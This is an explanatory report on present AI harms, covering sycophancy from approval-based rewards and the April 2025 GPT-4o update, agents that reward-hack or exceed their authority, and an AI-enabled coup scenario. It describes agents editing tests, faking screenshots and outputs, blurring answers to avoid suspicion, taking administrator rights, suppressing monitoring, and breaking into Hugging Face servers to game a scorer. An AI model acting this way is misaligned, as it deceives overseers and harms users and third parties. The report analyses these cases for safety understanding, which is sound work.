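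In an invented example, a chatbot has only two signals. The primary signal estimates how good an answer is, and the approval signal predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up. A user wants to spend her savings on opening a candle shop and asks what the chatbot thinks. An honest reply, which points out that the rent is higher than her expected sales, scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval. A flattering reply, which calls the plan brave and suggests names for the shop, scores 0.6 and 0.9.

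If the weight on approval is *w*, the weight on the primary signal is 1 − *w*. The honest reply's total is then 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*, or 0.9 − 0.5*w*. The flattering reply's total is 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, or 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The two totals are equal when *w* is 0.375. Training makes the honest reply more likely when *w* is below 0.375 and the flattering reply more likely when *w* is above it.

A chatbot can learn to flatter its users without anyone deciding that it should. User approval might start with a weight of 0.30 in the training objective, and three teams might each make a change that raises it by 0.03. Each team tests its own change alone, at 0.33, and finds that the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one. The company then releases all three changes together, which raises the weight to 0.39, and the flattering reply could now score higher.

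| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no changes) | 0.750 | 0.690 | Honesty |
| 0.33 (one change) | 0.735 | 0.699 | Honesty |
| 0.36 (two changes) | 0.720 | 0.708 | Honesty |
| 0.39 (three changes) | 0.705 | 0.717 | Flattery |

The threshold is the flattering reply's loss on the primary signal (here 0.3) divided by the sum of that loss and its gain on approval (0.5), which gives 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. A developer can therefore protect honesty by giving approval less weight or by making the primary signal better at detecting flattery. If the flattering reply scored only 0.3 on the primary signal, approval would need about 55% of the weight before flattery won.

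### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar seems to have happened to a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update changed the use of feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is an informed guess, since OpenAI presents it as an early assessment and doesn't say how much weight each change carried. It is plausible, because people tend to click thumbs-up when someone agrees with them.

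OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter statement, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

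Before the release, some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model to judge its behavior reported that this one felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". The user trial had much the same defect as the training, because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, and a model trained towards winning approval will naturally do well on a test of approval.

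Another gap in OpenAI's release process was that the danger of misuse could hold up a launch but, in effect, most kinds of unintended behaviour could not. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a launch, and it had no test for sycophancy at that stage, although the Model Spec discouraged it. After the update failed, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch too.

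### What flattery does to people

The best evidence that flattering models harm ordinary users is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026). The researchers first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11,587 prompts, in which a user described something they had done or might do, to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Then they had a language model judge whether each reply endorsed the action.

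On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It is unclear from the paper whether this is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models 48% more, which would put the models' rate at about 58% if the increase is relative, or 87% if it is in percentage points.

The results on the other two kinds of prompt are easier to interpret. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The other set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work, and the models' endorsement rate was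 47%. But that rate counts only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, and the typical model gave such a reply to about 1,400 of the statements. It therefore explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from the forum, where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot that flattered them about as much as leading commercial models do, and the rest talked to one that did not flatter them.

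| | Imagined quarrels, first experiment | Imagined quarrels, second experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

These figures compare people who got flattery with people who didn't. The effects were weakest for real conflicts, which matter most. Flattery about a real conflict raised participants' belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale, and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by about half a point on the same kind of scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and the share containing an apology or an admission of fault was 75% without flattery and 50% with it.

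Two easy remedies did not work. Flattery was no less effective in a cold, machine-like tone than in a warm one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less than one they believed a person had written, but the reply swayed them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral condition. Everyone got either approval or disapproval, because people tended to read attempts at a neutral reply as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical replies making people more contrite, and it is unclear from these results whether someone who talks to a flattering chatbot ends up worse off than someone who talks to no one. The researchers also measured what people said and intended straight after a single exchange, not what they did later. The harm they found is real but modest, and its duration is unknown. It matters mainly because so many people are exposed to it.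 Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

Participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A reward signal based on approval would capture this preference.

The candle-shop example exaggerated the preference for flattery, though. Suppose approval for the two replies were 0.8 and 0.9, a gap of about 12%. If the flattering reply still lost 0.3 on the primary signal, it would win only if approval had more than three quarters of the weight. If it lost only 0.03, approval would need less than a quarter. A mild preference for flattery is therefore most dangerous where the rest of the score barely penalizes it. This is likely with personal advice, because nobody can check an opinion about a quarrel the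 way they would check a sum.

### Deaths, delusions and the courts

Much more serious claims about chatbots have reached the courts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT cut their son off from the people who loved him and coached him towards his death (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits that November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. These plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

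In December 2025 the heirs of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. According to the police, her son killed her and then himself. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

The number of suits has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen in July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Private plaintiffs filed further suits the same week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, and two on behalf of users who say ChatGPT gave them psychosis.

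Not all of these suits are evidence of sycophancy. The Adams case is, if the allegations are true, because the chatbot validated a man's belief in a plot against him at the expense of accuracy. The Habib case is less clear. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT led him unprompted into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. That would be a terrible failure, but it doesn't obviously come from training on approval.

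OpenAI disputes the claims. In the Raine case, it told the court that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that went back several years, to before he first used it.

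The courts have so far ruled mostly on procedure. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve of the cases under one judge (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). A federal judge then refused to halt or dismiss a related suit by the estate of Adams's son, Courthouse News reported. In an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, the judge let most of a family's claims go ahead and rejected the argument that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Letting a claim go ahead does not mean the judge has found the alleged facts to be true. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) described families still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No court appears to have found that ChatGPT caused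 a death or a psychosis.

OpenAI has admitted that the April 2025 model reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended, and that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. In saying this, OpenAI did not concede that the model injured any particular person.

### How many users might be affected

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% express suicidal intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The groups may overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society puts the first two groups at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

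These numbers measure how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. People with psychosis use chatbots too, and some may have got good advice. Estimating the harm would require a comparison, for example between similar people who used a more flattering and a less flattering model. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a hundred of the 560,000, that would be 5,600 people in a week, but the true proportion could be much lower or much higher.

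The estimates also leave out the kind of harm that Cheng and colleagues measured. A man who decides after a chat that he owes his sister no apology isn't counted, because he shows no sign of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent.

OpenAI estimated in the same post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that its updated model fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often across a range of mental health topics. If that is right, developers can reduce the problem considerably once they look for it. However, the estimate relies on OpenAI's own definitions of a good reply and does not directly measure whether users were better off.

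### Whether sycophancy counts as misalignment

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the state attorneys general cite sycophancy, along with the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. If they are right, the model did what its developer wanted, so it was not misaligned in the narrow sense, even on a loose reading of that sense. The sycophancy would hardly be misuse either, unless OpenAI intended the harm itself and didn't merely accept it to keep people on the product.

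The flattery would still be misalignment in the wide sense, which covers users' intentions as well as the developer's. Someone could object that users got what they wanted, since they preferred the flattering model. But participants in the experiments often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They wanted an outside opinion and believed they had received one. A preference that depends on that false belief is poor evidence that they wanted flattery. (A person who asks for a pep talk before an interview and gets one has no such complaint.)

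The evidence on whether OpenAI wanted the flattery is mixed. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the April update within days, which suggests the flattery was not intended. But it released the update because users liked it, and it admits that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The account of what went wrong also comes from the company itself. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers in general have little incentive to curb flattery, because it attracts and keeps users. OpenAI probably did not want as much flattery as the April update produced, but it may have tolerated a milder version because people kept coming back. The lawsuits could produce documents that settle the question.

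A company can also choose an objective without choosing its consequences. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software used in American health care to select patients for extra help. Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict what each patient would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software ranked them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The makers had understandable practical reasons for targeting cost, and the software predicted it well, but they hadn't chosen to pass over sick people. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up clicks relies on a similar proxy,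 because the clicks stand in for good advice.

The other reply to the case, that the April update was a mistake, doesn't rule out misalignment. OpenAI made the mistake by choosing a bad reward signal, and the result was a model that pursued the wrong objective. Most misalignment would presumably start with such an error, since few developers would build a misaligned system deliberately. Shah and colleagues themselves class this kind of flattery as misalignment. It doesn't fit their category of mistakes well, because it doesn't usually depend on a fact the system lacked. It came from the reward, and it appeared in models from several companies in answer to thousands of different questions.

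Particular conversations may still involve mistakes in their sense. If a chatbot cheers on a user's decision to stop taking a medicine and has no way of knowing that it is an antipsychotic, the harm depends on a fact that nobody supplied. Missing information no longer explains the harm if the user has said what the medicine is. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case makes the alleged harm harder to call a mistake. The boy's long history of suicidal thoughts helps the company argue that ChatGPT did not cause his death. But OpenAI also says that he told the chatbot about this history, so if ChatGPT did encourage him, as his parents allege, it had the relevant information when it did so.

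By OpenAI's account, the April update was misaligned in the wide sense and on Shah and colleagues' loose reading of the narrow one. It is not known whether it was misaligned in the strict sense, which requires it to have acted knowingly. A model could flatter people because agreement has scored well, without representing OpenAI's objection at all, or it could represent that OpenAI would disapprove and flatter them anyway. The replies might be identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require examining the model's internal activity, which has not been done in the experiments or the lawsuits. Someone who reserves "misalignment" for the strict sense can therefore accept all the evidence about flattery and still call misalignment a future risk. That position would be much harder to defend if a system had clear instructions, wrote down that it was breaking them, and went ahead.

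## Present harm from misaligned objectives: agents that game their tasks or exceed their authority

Some AI agents have written that they were probably exceeding their authority, and then carried on. In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the other damage by agents is more mundane, such as deleted files, and much of it seems to come from ordinary errors. Those errors aren't evidence against the link between misalignment and long-term risk, so they need to be separated from cases of misalignment.

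### Why training can reward cheating

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to fix its refund program. A customer who paid £120 should get £120 back, but the program leaves out the £20 of tax and returns £100. Of the shop's ten automated tests, only the one that expects £120 fails. The agent can make all ten pass either by correcting the program or by editing that test so that it expects £100.

If an AI company trains an agent on tasks like this and uses the tests as the reward signal, both solutions earn the same score, although only one fixes the refunds. Editing the test is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward signal or test without doing what it is meant to measure.

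On long tasks, an agent can score higher by cheating than by working honestly. Suppose it gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step makes the tests fail. Honest work on a task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 90% for 5 steps, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. Suppose also that the agent can cheat by editing the tests so that they pass, and that a checker catches half of these attempts and gives them a score of zero. Cheating then succeeds 50% of the time however long the task is, so it has the better average score on tasks of more than 34 steps.

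A checker that catches 80% of the cheating moves the threshold to 79 steps but doesn't remove it. On an impossible task, honest work always scores zero, so cheating wins if it ever succeeds. The developer can change that by subtracting marks for cheating that the checker catches, or by rewarding the agent for saying that it can't do the job. (All this assumes that the agent tries cheating at least occasionally, because training can reinforce only what the agent actually does.)

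OpenAI found agents gaming their tasks in its own training runs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the testing set-up, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its reasoning beforehand, the agent raised the possibility of a "grading integrity issue" and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

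Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. According to the technical report OpenAI published the same day, the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. It was rewarded too, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

The harm from cheating depends on what the agent can reach. If the shop's agent can edit only a copy of the refund program, a programmer may notice the altered test, and the shop loses an afternoon. If the agent can also release the program, and it underpays 3,000 customers by £20 each, the shop owes them £60,000. An agent that can also edit the accounts could make them agree with the faulty program. Long tasks increase the harm because few people will check several hours of work line by line, and later steps may depend on the false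 result.

### How often agents cheat in tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published some of the clearest figures in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which mainly covers OpenAI's o3 model. Reward hacking, or cheating, here means getting round the scoring instead of solving the task. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

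METR thinks the difference may arise because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that connected the model to its tools was different. METR warns that it may also have missed some of o3's cheating on HCAST. It saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

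METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR found cheating in at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The cheats included searching for hidden test cases and writing exploits that modified themselves.

o3's 0.7% is a share of all runs, while this 16% is a share of successful runs on long tasks, so the two figures don't show that cheating became over twenty times as common. If 100 of 1,000 runs succeed and 16 of those involve cheating, the rate is 16% of successes but only 1.6% of all runs, not counting failed attempts to cheat. The figures do support the expectation that models cheat more on hard tasks. They also mean that about one in six apparent successes on the longest tasks may not have been a success.

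Some agents hide what they have done. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about METR's findings, describes an agent that made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as evidence that the work was finished. Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a question and made its estimate less precise so that the result would not look suspicious.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and on what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its transcript. That may no longer be true of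 agents in general. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state's attorney general, OpenAI said in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Whether the agents know they are cheating matters for the narrow sense of misalignment. METR (2025) attributes the cheating in its tests to misalignment, arguing that the models are aware users don't want it and cheat anyway. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

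The same overview cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that complicates this. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model wrote down a rationale, and Thaman thinks models often frame an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that does this may not represent the cheat as unwanted. So the strict sense fits only some of these episodes, while the wide sense fits all of them.

### Unintended objective, error or bad instruction

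Suppose an agent tidying a company's disk deletes a folder of contracts. If it mistook the contracts for duplicates, it made an error. If the manager told it to delete everything from before 2020 and forgot about the contracts, the instruction was bad. Or the manager may have asked for more free space, and the agent may have deleted the contracts because that was the quickest way to hit the target, although its notes show it knew people still needed them. Only this last case is evidence against pairing misalignment with long-term risk, because the agent pursued an objective nobody intended.

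If the user asked for the harmful action itself, the harm came from the instruction. Otherwise, a practical test is to imagine the agent had the fact it lacked. If it would then do what the user wanted, the harm came from an error. If it would still do something the user didn't want, the harm came from its objective. This test resembles Shah and colleagues' distinction between mistakes and misalignment, but it depends on what the agent does, so it doesn't require examining the model's internal activity.

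Researchers can sometimes run the test by repeating the task with the missing fact supplied. When they can't, the best evidence is what the agent wrote before it acted and whether the action would have raised its score. An apology written afterwards is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible one whatever caused the action.

Carelessness is hard to classify. An agent may delete the wrong folder because it didn't check, and it may not check because its training rewarded finished tasks and gave nothing for caution. Each deletion is then an error, but the habit that causes it comes from the reward signal. News reports rarely contain enough detail to show whether this is what happened. The table below treats such cases as errors, which favours the pairing.

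### Damage by agents in ordinary use

Reports of agents destroying their users' data have become common. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm by agents with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells security software and has a commercial interest in the problem. Atherton's roundup for early 2026 includes several such cases. The technology press has reported others, in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* and *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Many of these accounts are still allegations.

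| What the agent was doing | Reported loss | Likely cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code was working on a developer's computer | 48,000 files | Error | TechRadar |
| A Claude agent was renumbering pages for a law professor | A syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Error | Tom's Hardware |
| Claude Cowork was organising a desktop | A folder with 15 years of family photos | Error | Atherton |
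| Google's Antigravity was clearing a project's temporary files | An entire drive | Error | Atherton |
| Claude Code was changing the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club | The live database and its snapshots | Probably error | Atherton |
| An unsupervised agent had access to a production server | A finished television season | Unclear | Tom's Hardware |
| Amazon's Kiro was reportedly involved in an outage | 13 hours without a cloud-spending tool in mainland China | Unclear | Atherton |
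| A Cursor agent was working in PocketOS's test environment | The company's live database | Error, perhaps with overreach | Atherton |
| An agent called MJ Rathbun had a proposed code change rejected | A personal attack on a software maintainer | Perhaps an unintended objective | Atherton |

The loss of the 48,000 files was fairly clearly an error. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes it to a kind of link that makes one folder appear inside another. An agent that understood where the links led would presumably have left the files alone. The law professor's agent blamed its own "carelessness". That statement doesn't prove the cause, but the agent had nothing to gain by deleting pages it was renumbering.

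The PocketOS case is harder to classify. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and then the backups. Deleting the database was almost certainly an error, since it did nothing for the agent's task, but using the key may not have been. If nobody had given the agent that key, and it would have used it anyway to finish the task, then it was putting completion ahead of the limits on its access. Smith's account is only weak evidence for that.

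The MJ Rathbun affair involved no lost data. After a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used charting tool, closed the agent's proposed change, the agent allegedly published a blog post accusing the maintainer personally. It is difficult to see what missing fact would have led it to behave better. But if the agent's owner had told it to retaliate against people who turned it down, this would be misuse. (The maintainer's luck didn't improve. Ars Technica covered the story and then had to retract its article, because it had printed apparently AI-generated text as the maintainer's own words.)

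Someone who considers misuse the near-term risk and misalignment the long-term one can accept nearly everything in this table. Most of it shows that agents make damaging errors when people give them more access than they need, which doesn't show that the agents pursue the wrong objective. Agents misreporting their work would be better evidence of that, but nobody has a good estimate of how much harm this does outside tests, partly because a user who believes a fake screenshot has no reason to report it.

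### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had removed some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The model responsible for most of what followed was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release.

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the weakness.

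According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation, but between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were mostly stuck on their tasks. OpenAI found that the unsolved tasks, which make up 22% of the test, were 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

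Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the full report that within about four hours the agents could work out the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look like honest work.

These efforts were surprisingly organised. The agent that started the board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. The second agent then assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing by ending their runs early to see how the scorer would react. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy, although OpenAI also found agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests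 to stop.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, more than half of those that used the board but at most a few per cent of all the agents in the test. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that stealing answers mattered less. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. Both motives appear in the agents' reasoning, and in either case the aim was a passing score. The attack was pointless, because the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

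Hugging Face was the main victim. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. But it had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the attack to the police.

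When Hugging Face published that statement on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July. By then, agents had also taken control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

METR's account has limits. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The exact counts may be somewhat off, but the main facts are secure because OpenAI, which has the most to lose from them, reports them too.

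#### What kind of failure it was

The break-in wasn't misuse, because nobody intended the harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

A bad instruction is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI told the agents to hack, gave them impossible tasks and enormous amounts of time to reason, and offered them no good way to give up. That helps explain why they looked for a way around the test. But as KQED points out, OpenAI hadn't told them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

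The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked, and if someone had corrected them, they would probably not have broken into Hugging Face. They would then have submitted the flags they had obtained by cheating, which OpenAI didn't want either. The correction would have changed their method but not their objective, so the break-in is a case of an unintended objective.

Some of the agents seem to have known they were doing something wrong. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the intended scope, but that the goal was a solution. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope for their tasks. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what goes on inside a model, and "arguably" leaves some room for doubt. Still, these agents fit even the strict version of the narrow sense of "misalignment" about as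 well as any real system could without a study of its internal activity. People who use the word only in that sense can therefore no longer say that misalignment hasn't harmed anyone.

The agents' deception was more limited. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents faked the output of a command, always on a small scale. They were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely tried to fool people.

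#### How far the test conditions explain it

The strongest reason to discount the case is that OpenAI had weakened the agents' safeguards. Fortune (2026) made this point the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, and reported that experts considered the incident far from the worst behaviour safety researchers fear. In early experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If these results hold up, customers are much less likely than testers to see such behaviour.

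However, removing a safeguard doesn't give a model an objective. OpenAI traces the behaviour to training, where agents had repeatedly earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems they should have left alone. The harm also reached Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation but had to clean up afterwards.

The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat.

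California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of them. It is asking the court to order changes at the company and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

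OpenAI's own account partly supports the claim that it could have foreseen the break-in. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. In late June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided that they didn't need to stop it. If the state is right, OpenAI was negligent and is responsible for the harm, but the break-in still wouldn't be misuse, because failing to contain an agent is different from using it to cause harm.

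### How the harm compares with misuse

People who misuse agents have so far done more documented damage than agents with unintended objectives. Misuse accounts for the data thefts in Anthropic's September report, the attacks on Swiss infrastructure and a great deal of fraud. Unintended objectives have been linked to one serious break-in, a number of cheating incidents that mostly stayed inside tests, and a few ambiguous cases among customers. Even if we added all the deleted databases, which mostly come from errors, the damage would still be less than that from misuse.

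The evidence on both sides of this comparison is incomplete. Security companies and the police at least look for misuse, whereas the companies that build AI agents hold most of the evidence about misaligned ones. If California's figures are correct, the public knew about only a third of OpenAI's incidents. Successful cheating also looks like good work, so the known cases may be disproportionately clumsy ones.

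The difference in harm comes mainly from a difference in goals, not ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found previously unknown security flaws, stole credentials and moved from one system to another, much as skilled criminals do. Criminals would then have sold the data or demanded a ransom, but the agents were only trying to get a passing score and had no use for anything else they found.

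## The case that misuse is also a long-term danger

Most recorded misuse ends when the criminals have been paid or caught. Some researchers expect the worst misuse to come later, from rulers and the heads of AI companies, and think its effects could outlive everyone who took part. If they are right, only the milder kinds of misuse fit the label "near-term risk".

### How a ruler could stop needing other people

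Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the main scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They start from the fact that even dictators need other people to fire the guns, collect the taxes and run the power stations, and that any of these people can refuse, strike, leak or change sides. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

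The scenario can begin for ordinary reasons. A government buys robots and drones that can replace soldiers because it fears a rival that is buying them too. A coup wouldn't require the whole army to be automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Somebody then has to decide whom the machines obey. Forethought expects pressure to make them follow the law, but also expects leaders to push for personal loyalty. A head of state can make a respectable argument for this because they are already commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at that stage. The flaw stays hidden until the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry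 it out.

Much the same could happen in government offices. States often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could use those powers selectively, for instance by auditing every donor to the opposition. A human official might refuse or tell a journalist, but a loyal AI system wouldn't.

AI also makes a state's opponents easier to find. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an introductory guide to objections about AI risk, describes security expert Bruce Schneier's argument that AI can search all of a city's phone calls and camera footage to build a profile of one person. Spies used to need a suspect before they could start collecting information, but a state that records everyone can pick the suspect afterwards and look through their past.

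Once the ruler is in power, strikes and civil disobedience lose most of their force, because the regime no longer needs the strikers' work. The ruler can also replace the allies who helped with the coup and would otherwise be well placed to carry out the next one. The remaining threat is the ruler's death, which in an ordinary dictatorship can set off a fight among the heirs. Forethought suggests that AI systems could preserve the ruler's goals and keep pursuing them far into the future, so the regime wouldn't need an heir who shared them.

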